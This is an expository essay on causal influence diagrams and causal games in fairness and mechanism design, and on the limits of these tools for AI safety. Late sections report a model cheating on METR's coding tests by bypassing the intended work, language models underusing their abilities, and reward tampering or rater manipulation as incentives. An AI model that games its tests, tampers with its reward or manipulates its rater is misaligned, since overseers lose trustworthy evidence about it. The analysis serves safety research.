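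In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Ann would gain nothing by winning with a bid of £100, so she should bid less. How much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. For example, if there are two bidders and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, both bidding half their value is an equilibrium.

The seller can turn this auction into one that rewards honesty by asking both bidders for their values and entering half of each value as a bid. Lying would then have the same effect as bidding something other than half one's value in the original auction, which did not benefit the bidder. The *revelation principle* generalizes this construction: any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also come from a mechanism that asks players for their private information and makes honest answers an equilibrium. A designer can therefore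 consider only truthful mechanisms. Much of the classical theory consists of theorems about what these mechanisms can achieve, such as which of them earns the seller the most.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say their work has much the same aim as mechanism design but looks rather different in practice. They assume the designer builds the agent and chooses its objective, so the designer doesn't have to persuade the agent to reveal what it wants. Private information matters only if some kinds of agent or objective are harder to build than others. Their main difficulty is the causal structure of the agent's environment, which they say is of little interest in most of mechanism design. A typical redesign is to withhold an applicant's school from the grade predictor, which changes the predictor's incentives by removing a path from the graph.

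A government that wants to change how firms hire is in a different position because it did not design the workers or the firms. Mishra and colleagues use causal games for such problems and call the approach *causal mechanism design*.

### Four ways to change a game

The analysis starts with a list of basic changes, called primitive interventions. The examples use the job market game, in which a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to offer a job.

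| Primitive intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace the way a variable gets its value | Send every worker to university |
| Replace a decision rule, the way an agent chooses its rule, or the distribution or payoff function behind another variable | Tax university, which changes the worker's payoff function |
| Add a variable | Introduce an aptitude test whose result the firm can see |
| Remove a variable | Abolish university |

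Designers can combine these changes. For instance, to hide education from the firm, they replace the job offer's inputs with a list that leaves out university. The order can matter, since setting a variable to one value and then to another leaves it at the second.

Mishra and colleagues define an intervention as any function that takes the probability distributions produced by a game's equilibria and returns those produced by the equilibria of a changed game. They prove that the list of four primitive interventions is complete, in the sense that some sequence of them can carry out any such change. This differs from the completeness of a graphical criterion. Their proof adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and then specifies how each agent chooses its rule. Because it allows the designer to replace the whole game, the proof gives no guidance on which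 small change would achieve a particular goal.

### Changes that only some agents know about

To predict the effect of changes that only some agents know about, Mishra and colleagues solve the game in stages and fix each agent's rule at the stage that matches what that agent knows. They prove that there is always a sequence of changes that includes such a stage for every agent, though it may have to undo some changes. For the worker with a rival job offer and the firm with undisclosed quotas, the sequence can add the offer, remove it, and then add the quotas.

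The published pseudocode appears to fix each agent's rule just before applying the changes that the agent is supposed to know about, but the definitions and worked examples require applying those changes first. The algorithm also picks one equilibrium at random at each stage, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to consider every possible equilibrium.

### A reward that makes things worse

Mishra and colleagues illustrate partial knowledge with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with Alice's first:

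| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both defect and the total payoff is −4. Mishra and colleagues imagine a sadistic designer who wants the prisoners to spend as long as possible in prison. The designer can simply raise the sentence for mutual defection from two years each to three. Both still defect, since three years is better than the five they would get by cooperating alone, and the total falls to −6. Any sentence below five years works the same way. The change doesn't alter anyone's best response, so it doesn't matter who knows about it.

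A more surprising method is to offer a reward. The designer tells Alice, but not Bob, that both prisoners will go free if they both cooperate. Alice now sees two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects as before, the total payoff is −5 when she cooperates and −4 when she defects. The average is −4.5, so the offer makes the prisoners worse off by half a year in total.

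Mishra and colleagues describe two versions of this scheme. In one, the reward is real but hidden from Bob. In the other, the designer withdraws it after Alice has chosen. They say both versions give −4.5, but their algorithm gives this result only for the second. There, Alice chooses first, in a game where Bob seems to face the same rewards as she does. In the first version, the algorithm fixes Bob's rule before Alice chooses. Bob is then certain to defect, so Alice defects too, and the total stays at −4.

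The difference comes from what Alice thinks Bob knows. If she realises that nobody has told him about the reward, she has no reason to cooperate. The framework records which changes each agent knows about, but does not separately represent what agents believe about one another's knowledge. Instead, the order in which the algorithm fixes their rules determines those beliefs. This is a serious gap for a designer who plans to tell people different things.

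The reward is also fragile because, if Bob cooperates, Alice gets 0 whether she cooperates and goes free or defects. If Bob defects, cooperating is worse for her. Hammond and colleagues discuss a stricter equilibrium, called *trembling-hand perfect*, in which each agent's policy must remain a best response when the others occasionally make mistakes. In games with two agents, this excludes any policy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, so Alice would defect and the total would again be −4. A slightly larger reward would avoid this problem by making cooperation strictly better for Alice if she expected Bob to cooperate.

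### Changing which rules depend on which

Some design goals concern the structure of a game instead of its payoffs. In the mechanised graph, which has an extra node for each agent's decision rule, an arrow runs from the worker's rule to the firm's. A designer might want to remove this arrow so that the firm's best hiring rule no longer depends on how the worker decides whether to go to university.

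One method is to impose a rule on the firm, for example by making it reject everyone. Mishra and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of mechanism design, which tries to change behaviour while leaving agents free to choose. Their alternative is to intervene on university, for example by sending every worker there. The firm then knows that its applicants are a fair sample of all workers, whatever the workers would have chosen. But this method also takes away an agent's choice, in this case the worker's.

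They also explain how to find the smallest set of variables a designer must alter to break such a dependence, which they call the *minimum intervention set*. Two paths make the firm's rule depend on the worker's:

worker's rule → university ← temperament → firm's payoff

worker's rule → university

The variables to alter form the smallest set that includes, for each path, at least one variable with an arrow pointing into it along that path. These variables are university and the firm's payoff on the first path, and only university on the second, so altering university is enough. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the size of this set to measure how robust a dependence is to outside interference.

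Hiding education from the firm also breaks the dependence, although the job offer is on neither list. This changes what the firm knows without cutting an arrow on either path, so a designer who relied on the lists would overlook this option.

With the payoffs from the job market game, a firm that can't see education hires everyone, just as it does when every worker has a degree, so no worker has a reason to go to university. Workers get 5 each, compared with an average of 3.5 in the equilibrium where they all go, and the firm does as well as before. But if fewer than a third of workers were hard-working, the same change to the graph would leave every worker with 0, because the firm would do better by rejecting everyone.

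A designer might instead want to hide or reveal information without changing the dependences between decision rules. Mishra and colleagues call a change *incentive invariant* if it neither adds nor removes any arrow into a decision rule from another rule, a payoff function or a distribution. Hiding education is not incentive invariant, because it removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

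An intervention can be incentive invariant under the definition and still change an agent's incentives. If the designer reveals each worker's temperament to the firm, the firm learns nothing more from a degree. Its best policy is then to hire the hard workers and reject the lazy ones, and its average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The firm no longer has a reason to care about education, but the intervention counts as incentive invariant because every arrow between the rules remains. The firm's rule still depends on the worker's in the technical sense that, if no worker of some kind ever goes to university, any response to a graduate of that kind is optimal.

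### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Hammond and colleagues apply causal games to a real policy proposal that would change the game's structure. British home insurers used to offer new customers low prices and charge them more at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, proposed banning insurers from charging different prices to new and existing customers. In the graph, the ban removes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the prices the firms set.

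Their model has two firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. The parameters mostly come from data for 2013 to 2018. A policy costs a firm £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. "Savvy" customers, who make up 72% of the total, will switch insurers if they save more than the £38 it costs them in time and trouble. The rest never switch. The firms don't know which kind of customer they are dealing with. Hammond and colleagues assume that 60% of customers start with the first firm.

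The regulator expected fewer customers to switch, lower prices for those who renewed, and a benefit to customers on average. The model supports only the first of these predictions:

| | No ban | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 or £250 | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 or £250 | £224 |
| Average benefit to customers | £52 | About £23 | £72 |

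With the ban, the larger firm charges £288 and the smaller one £250. According to Hammond and colleagues, a firm that has to charge everyone the same price gains more by exploiting customers who won't leave than by attracting new ones. They find that customers benefit only if the regulator also makes switching free for savvy customers.

However, the prices under the ban do not appear to be an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, the larger firm's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. If they all stay, the smaller firm can cut its price by £1, attract all of them, and double its expected profit. If they all switch, the larger firm can cut its price by £1, keep them, and more than triple its own. However these customers split, at least one firm gains by cutting its price, and the same is true at the £224 prices. So the case study shows how to turn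 a regulator's predictions into precise questions about a causal game, but its numbers are not good evidence against the ban. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified, and they don't compare its predictions with what happened in the market.

### Making sure that workers get jobs

Other goals are numerical, such as keeping a probability within some range or maximising the players' total payoff. In one example, Mishra and colleagues want a change to the job market game that makes the worker at least as likely to get a job as before. Because a game can have several equilibria, they compare the worst equilibrium of the new game with the best one of the old:

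lowest P(job) in the new game ≥ highest P(job) in the original game

In some equilibria of the original game every worker gets a job, so a change meets this standard only if it guarantees workers a job. The original game would already meet the standard if agents never randomised, but in the equilibrium where hard-working workers go to university only half the time, the firm hires all graduates and only 80% of non-graduates.

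Mishra and colleagues give the probability of getting a job in this equilibrium as 9/10. That is correct for hard-working workers (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9), but for lazy workers, who never go, the probability is 0.8. The two kinds are equally common, so the overall probability is 0.85. This is still less than 1, so their conclusion holds.

Their solution is to move the game to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working. The firm then does best to hire every worker it meets. In one kind of equilibrium, nobody goes to university and workers get a payoff of 5. In another, everyone goes and gets 4, because the firm would reject too many applicants without degrees for skipping university to be worthwhile. That threat makes little sense when the firm knows that everyone is hard-working, and trembling-hand perfection would rule it out.

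Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that governments can tax and reward people but usually can't change their temperament. Hiding education from the firm meets the same standard without changing anyone, because a firm that can't see degrees hires everyone.

A large enough tax on university can also meet it. Going to university already costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy worker 2, and a job is worth 5. If the tax is above 4, university costs both types more than a job is worth, so nobody goes or pays the tax, and the firm hires everyone.

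A tax of 3.5 can do harm because it makes university too expensive for lazy workers but not for hard-working ones. This creates an equilibrium in which only hard workers go to university and only they get jobs. In another equilibrium, half of the hard workers go and the firm hires only a tenth of those without degrees.

| Change to the game | Probability of a job | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
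| None | 0.85 or 1 | 3.5, 4 or 5 |
| Everyone is hard-working | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Education hidden from the firm | 1 | 5 |
| Tax of 3.5 on university | 0.325, 0.5 or 1 | 0.25, 0.5 or 5 |
| Tax above 4 on university | 1 | 5 |

Neither tax changes the graph, so the designer has to solve the game to discover that one tax guarantees jobs and the other may leave most workers without jobs.

### Committing to a policy

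A player can sometimes do better by giving up the freedom to respond to others. In a causal game, this kind of *commitment* is an intervention that fixes the player's decision rule before the others choose theirs. Mishra and colleagues use an example by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer, in which a leader chooses between T and B and a follower chooses between L and R. The leader's payoff comes first:

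| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower expects T and plays L, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower plays R and the leader gets 3. The follower's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2.

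The leader can do even better by committing to randomise. If the leader plays T with probability p, the follower gets p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so it is willing to play R as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader's payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 2/3.

| Leader's commitment | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | 3 | 2 |
| T half the time | 3.5 | 1 |
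| T two-thirds of the time | 3.67 | 0.67 |

Mishra and colleagues point out that commitment can benefit both players, as committing to B does. But the leader's best commitment leaves the follower worse off than no commitment would. It also relies on the follower choosing R when the two options are equally good, although the leader could get almost as much by playing T slightly less often.

A commitment helps only if the follower knows about it. If the leader secretly commits to B, the follower still plays L. Mishra and colleagues say the leader then gets 2, but under their payoffs the leader gets 1, which is worse than not committing.

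The follower must also believe that the commitment will last. Once the follower has chosen R, the leader would rather switch to T and get 4. The intervention rules this out by assumption, but a real leader would need a contract, a reputation or something else to enforce the policy. Randomised commitments are especially hard to check, because a single choice of T is consistent with almost any value of p.

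### What the graph leaves out

Causal games can represent private information. Vonk and colleagues describe the standard model, in which each player has a private *type* and all players have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of types is. In the job market game, the worker's type is their temperament. Hammond and colleagues likewise assume that every agent knows the game's probabilities and payoffs, and they leave to other work the case where agents disagree about them.

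Causal games lack a theory of how to design rules for players with private information. The graph alone is not enough, as first-price and second-price auctions show. The two have the same graph because in both, each bidder's value affects their bid, and each bidder's payoff depends on their own value and everyone's bids. They differ only in their payoff functions, and that difference determines whether honest bidding is optimal. A graphical criterion can't distinguish the two auctions, so a designer can't use one to choose between them.

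Mishra and colleagues let the designer change payoff functions, so their primitive interventions can produce a second-price auction. But they have no counterpart to the revelation principle, which would reduce the number of designs to consider, and no method for finding the best one. The designer has to propose a change and solve the game to see its effect. The graph is more helpful for deciding who should know what, because it can show that a piece of information would make no difference whatever the payoffs.

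Multiple equilibria are another difficulty. Mishra and colleagues sometimes require a result to hold in every equilibrium and sometimes pick one at random, while Hammond and colleagues average over the equilibria of their insurance model with equal weights. Requiring the result in every equilibrium is the safest choice, but it can rule out a change that would almost certainly work. Random selection and equal weighting need some reason to think the equilibria are equally likely, and neither paper gives one. Classical mechanism design has this problem too, but a second-price auction largely avoids it because honest bidding is a best response whatever the other bidders do.

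These methods also have little testing behind them. Mishra and colleagues describe their examples as pedagogical and leave larger ones to future work.

Research on *strategic classification* studies people who change their behaviour in response to a known decision rule, such as applicants who prepare for whatever test a university uses. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use ordinary causal models to distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the features a classifier uses but not the quality it is meant to predict, while improvement changes that quality. They prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, because the designer has to know which features affect the quality.

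Causal games take that knowledge as given. In the job market game, a degree can't make anyone a better employee, so hiding degrees from the firm looks like a good policy. If university did teach useful skills, the same policy would remove the worker's reason to acquire them. A government would have to find out whether university teaches useful skills before it could draw the right graph.

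## What the analysis assumes about graphs, optimality and goals

The argument for hiding degrees from employers depends on having the right graph. The graphical results in general assume that the analyst knows the graph, that the graph stays the same, that the decision maker chooses optimally, and that it pursues the utility the analyst wrote down. Even then, the graph shows only whether an incentive is possible, so anyone who wants to know its size needs another method. These conditions suit some systems much better than others:

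| | Trained classifier | Players in a designed game | Advanced AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst knows the graph | Yes near the model, less so for the causes of its inputs | Yes for the rules, less so for the players' circumstances | Yes for the objective, but not for everything the agent can affect |
| Graph stays the same | Until the population or the data changes | Until someone finds a new move | The agent may add connections itself |
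| Decisions are optimal | Often nearly, and developers can check | An assumption about every player at once | Nobody knows the optimal policy |
| Utility is the written one | Yes, on data like the training data | An estimate of what people want | An open question |
| Someone can measure the strength | From data | By solving the game with numbers | Mostly by testing the finished system |

### Who draws the graph

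In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but add that these often follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective. This is true of part of the grade predictor's graph. Its developers decide which facts it receives and how to score it, so they know every arrow into the prediction and the accuracy score.

The fairness results also depend on the arrows that lead from race to high school, education and grades, which developers do not choose. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using experts, earlier studies or data to work out which arrows belong in the graph. A developer might know, for instance, that ability affects both test scores and job performance, even if they cannot measure ability. But an employer and a job applicant who accuses it of discrimination may disagree about these arrows, and critics such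 as Kohler-Hausmann doubt that race belongs in the graph as a cause at all.

An auction designer is in a better position, because the rules specify who sees which bids and who pays what. A government intervening in a job market knows its own tax rules but has to estimate the rest.

The hardest case is a model that acts on the open internet. Its developers know what they reward, but they would also have to list every path by which its actions could affect the reward. The safety results rely on certain arrows being absent from the graph. For the grid with rocks and diamonds, someone can read the program to check that an arrow should be absent, but nobody can do this for the internet. If the agent can send a message that influences the person who rates its work, and the graph omits that path, the analysis may wrongly rule out an incentive to manipulate the rater.

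Giving up on graphs would not avoid the problem. In their series on causal foundations, Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model. This claim goes further than their proofs, since they leave the question of which types strictly require a causal model to future work.

### Could the agent supply the model?

An agent that acts successfully in a complicated environment presumably knows something about how that environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which may consist of several subgoals in order. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least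 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query its policy can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We could ask the agent to make the door open either at most three times in ten pulls or more than three times, and to commit to one alternative with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If we repeat this with other thresholds, the point where the agent switches will be close to the true frequency.

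With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.11. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0067, almost seven times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about rare events, which limits what a designer could learn from the method about rare opportunities to tamper with a reward.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer sequences of subgoals, and the models recovered from these agents were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its actions need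 not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The recovered model is not a complete causal graph, because transition probabilities usually can't show which of two variables affects the other when both change at the same moment. Richens and colleagues summarise an earlier result, by Richens and Everitt (2024), as showing that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in its environment, as opposed to new goals. An agent could therefore be good at many tasks in one environment without knowing the direction of every arrow that an incentive analysis needs.

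The word "contain" also suggests more than the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The proof covers only environments the agent fully observes, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove. Richens and colleagues hope that recovered models will help with safety, including with proposals to avoid bad incentives, but they leave methods that work at scale to future research.

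### When the graph changes

Everitt and colleagues concede in *Agent Incentives* that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. This problem is usually manageable for a classifier. One graph can describe one year's applicants, and the university can draw another if students start choosing schools to get a better prediction.

In a game, the mechanised graph represents how players respond to one another's decision rules, but only using moves the analyst has included. The single-agent criteria treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, which can give the wrong answer even within one AI system. In actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design, two parts learn together. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward each action will bring. If an analyst treats the critic's scores as fixed, the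 state of the world has no path to the actor's utility, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which states bring reward.

The redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones, could fail in the same way if its developers kept retraining the click model on users the recommender had already influenced. The click model would then act as a critic and score opinion-changing posts higher, although the diagram for any single recommendation would still have no path from influenced opinions to the reward. Frequent retraining breaks the condition Everitt and colleagues give for using the single-agent criterion, that nothing else in the system may adapt to the change under consideration. They take this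 condition from *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper by Zachary Kenton and others.

An advanced agent could also change the graph, for instance by writing a program that links two systems. An analyst could allow for this by drawing every arrow that might ever exist, but the criteria rule out incentives only where paths are missing, so they would then rule out almost none.

### What a missing path guarantees

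The absence of a path required for a response incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable in question, such as gender. Training may still produce another optimal policy that responds to gender. Ashurst and colleagues give the same warning about their criteria.

Exact ties may be rare, but training can't reliably distinguish policies that are nearly tied. Suppose two predictors disagree about 200 of the 10,000 applicants in a sample. On each of those 200, the predictor that ignores gender has a 52.5% chance of being the correct one. It is the better predictor, but the other will still make fewer mistakes in about one in five such samples.

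The guarantee for instrumental control incentives holds for all policies, not only optimal ones. If no path leads from the decision through a variable to the utility, no policy gains utility through that variable, though side effects remain possible.

The three kinds of system differ in how close they are to optimal. If a classifier has only a few simple inputs, developers can check how far it falls short of optimal by comparing its predictions with the average outcome for each combination of inputs. The optimality assumption is more demanding in a game, because each player must respond optimally to everyone else's policy, and one player's mistake can change what is best for the others.

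Nobody knows the best policy for an AI agent with a complicated task, so nobody can measure how far the agent falls short of it. An agent that overlooks a way to tamper with its reward today may find it after more training. A correctly drawn graph with no path for tampering would therefore be more reassuring than a test in which the agent didn't tamper. The theorem about world models has an advantage here because it requires the agent only to be competent, not optimal.

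### Does the system pursue the written utility?

The developers of a classifier choose its loss function, and training adjusts the model to reduce that loss. In a game, the payoffs are the analyst's estimate of what people want. The job market game, for instance, subtracts from the worker's payoff for going to university, but some people enjoy university.

An AI agent may learn a goal that coincided with its reward during training. If a robot mouse is trained to find cheese that is always on the right, it might learn to seek cheese or just to go right, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour until someone moved the cheese. A diagram with "cheese" as the utility would describe the training process correctly but might be wrong about the mouse's goal.

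MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how well a utility function explains behaviour. They compare the system's choices with the predictions of a model that favours options with higher expected utility but sometimes makes mistakes. The model chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d]), where β controls how strongly it favours the better options. If there are k options, the score for a single decision is

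max over β of E[log(model's probability of the actual choice) − log(1/k)]

The score is therefore the model's improvement over random guessing, with β chosen to fit the behaviour best. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts what each mouse does. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

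If the goal is unknown, one can still apply the measure by searching many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this if one suspects that a recommender is influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. They also prove that if some intermediate variables d-separate an agent's decisions from its target, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, an agent with a goal for next week will also appear to have a goal for tomorrow. The theorem resembles the analysis of instrumental control incentives.

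They tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As the agent took more random actions, its score fell for both the true reward and the best-fitting utility. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the true reward fell even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fit a utility that favoured those squares in particular.

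Measuring goal-directedness this way requires an environment in which different policies can be run, and it may take too much computation for large systems. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the analyst omits the variable the system is optimising, the score may be misleadingly low. An analyst who left that variable out of the causal graph could easily leave it out of the measurement too, so the measure is not an independent check on the graph.

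It also can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that goes right, if the cheese never moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish them, as in *Discovering Agents*, where Kenton and others identify agents by whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. That method gives only a yes or no answer about whether a system is an agent, and the analyst must first label by hand which variables are ordinary and which represent the mechanisms behind them.

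### Language models that don't try hard enough

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask whether a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can take any number of noisy measurements. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers test how well the model measures when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Two random blocks have an average total height of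 15 cm, so a model that could reach 17 cm but whose towers average 16 cm scores 0.5.

Other tasks require the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia distract it. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were compatible with full use. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead.

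This matters for value of information because the extra measurements would have helped with the stated goal without lowering the task's score, so an optimal agent with that goal would have taken them. The models may have skipped them because they also had other goals, such as keeping their answers short, which developers may train them to do. The experiment measured only the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether this is the reason. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

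The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the score measures a fairly stable property. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models are now well over a year old. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses.

### A model that games its tests

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

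METR normally reports a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating, according to figures in R&D World:

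| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and discarding the attempts removed much of the data on long tasks.

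In the test, as in the reward tampering diagrams, one path leads from the model's actions to the score through a working program, and another bypasses the intended work. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the second path. This doesn't prove that it wanted a high score, since it may have learned habits that earned reward in training or misunderstood what the rules allowed. But it does show that designers can't assume a capable model will ignore such a path.

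This evaluation and the block-stacking one used different models and tasks and measured different things, so together they don't show that models have gone from trying too little to trying too hard.

### Possible incentives and likely ones

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by other models tested on the same tasks with the same software, although the causal graph is essentially the same for all of them. The graph can't explain that difference because it doesn't show how strong an incentive is. An engineer who finds ten possible incentives but has time to remove only two needs other evidence to decide which two matter most.

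This is especially a problem when almost every realistic graph allows the unwanted incentive, as with introduced unfairness. In simulations, at most a fifth of the models that met a criterion widened the gap by more than 0.01.

With a classifier, developers can usually measure the effect directly once they have data. Ashurst and colleagues see the graph as most useful before a system exists, or when an outsider can't see its outputs. In a game, an analyst can assign numbers to the payoffs and solve for the equilibria, but the result depends on how accurate those numbers are.

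Developers of an AI agent often have neither option, because they can't put reliable numbers on everything it might do and can observe its behaviour only after building it. Tests can then measure how often it exploits the loopholes they contain, as METR's did, but not how often it would exploit a loophole that nobody thought to include.

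## What use outside AI safety shows about a safety tool

Trained classifiers and designed games are easier to analyse than advanced AI agents, so applying causal influence diagrams to them might show whether the diagrams work before anyone relies on them for safety. But only use on real problems in fairness and mechanism design would show this. People have done little of that so far, and much of the published work comes from the researchers who developed the diagrams.

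### Who has used the fairness and game results

Everitt and many of his co-authors belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose website gives its aim as designing "safe and fair AI algorithms". Most of the main works on fairness and games have an author from this group:

| Work | Subject | Link to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | Introduced unfairness | Carey and Everitt are co-authors |
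| Hammond and colleagues | Causal games | Written by the group |
| Mishra and colleagues | Mechanism design | Two of the three authors also worked on causal games with Hammond |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Fair utility functions | No shared authors |
| Vonk and colleagues | Deterrence | No shared authors |

None of these works describes a regulator, auditor or company using the methods. Hammond and colleagues come closest, since they used their insurance model to examine a rule that a regulator had proposed, but they chose the case themselves. Jørgensen and colleagues used real data on defendants, but only to train a model of their own. Companies could be using the diagrams without publishing anything about it.

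Researchers outside the group took up the diagrams for safety sooner than for fairness. In their 2021 progress post, Everitt and colleagues mention others using the diagrams to analyse whether an unambitious agent would have an incentive to break out of its box, to explain a way of learning rewards that the agent can't influence, and to try to make agents indifferent to human intervention. These researchers were not entirely separate from the group, because Marcus Hutter co-wrote both the work on unambitious agents and the group's paper on reward tampering.

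### The PyCID library

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free Python library for drawing and analysing causal influence diagrams. Earlier Python tools for influence diagrams were hard to install and did not cover causal diagrams or diagrams with several agents.

A user lists the arrows and specifies which nodes are decisions and utilities. One command then returns the variables that could have a given incentive, and another deletes an arrow so the user can see which incentives disappear. The paper applies the library's commands in the same way to a fairness problem, the grade predictor, and a safety problem, the recommender.

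If the user also supplies probabilities and payoffs, PyCID can find optimal policies and equilibria. In one example, two self-driving taxis choose in turn between waiting at an expensive hotel and a cheap one. A taxi alone at the expensive hotel gets 5, and one alone at the cheap hotel gets 3. If both choose the same hotel, each gets 2 at the expensive one or 1 at the cheap one.

PyCID finds three equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. In one of them, the second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, so the first chooses the cheap one. But if the first taxi had gone to the expensive hotel, the second would have done better at the cheap one. The library can rule out equilibria that rest on such empty threats, which leaves only the one where the first taxi goes to the expensive hotel and the second goes to the cheap one.

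The 2021 version of the library could test for incentives only in diagrams with a single decision. It could calculate the value of information, but not the strength of a response incentive or an instrumental control incentive. Fox and colleagues planned to add the missing features and invited researchers from any field to try the library.

Few people seem to have done so. In August 2025, the *pycid* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed 41 downloads in a month and no other packages that depended on the library. Four of the paper's six authors had made 564 of the 611 changes to the code up to March 2023. Members of the group had also filed 53 of the 62 bug reports and requests. The other nine came from nine different accounts, one of which has the same name as the deterrence paper's first author. As of May 2026, the latest release dated from September 2023, according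 to GitPedia's *Pycid* page.

Citations are harder to count. In March 2026, the *PyCID* page on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, listed one citing work. That count is too low, since Vonk and colleagues also cite the library.

These figures are a weak measure of the ideas' influence, because anyone can apply the graphical criteria to a small diagram by hand. But they suggest that few people are analysing diagrams large enough to need software.

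### Applying causal games to deterrence

The clearest case of outsiders adopting causal games is an overview by Vonk and colleagues, who work at Leiden University, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Tecnologico de Monterrey. They wrote it to help practitioners choose and build such models.

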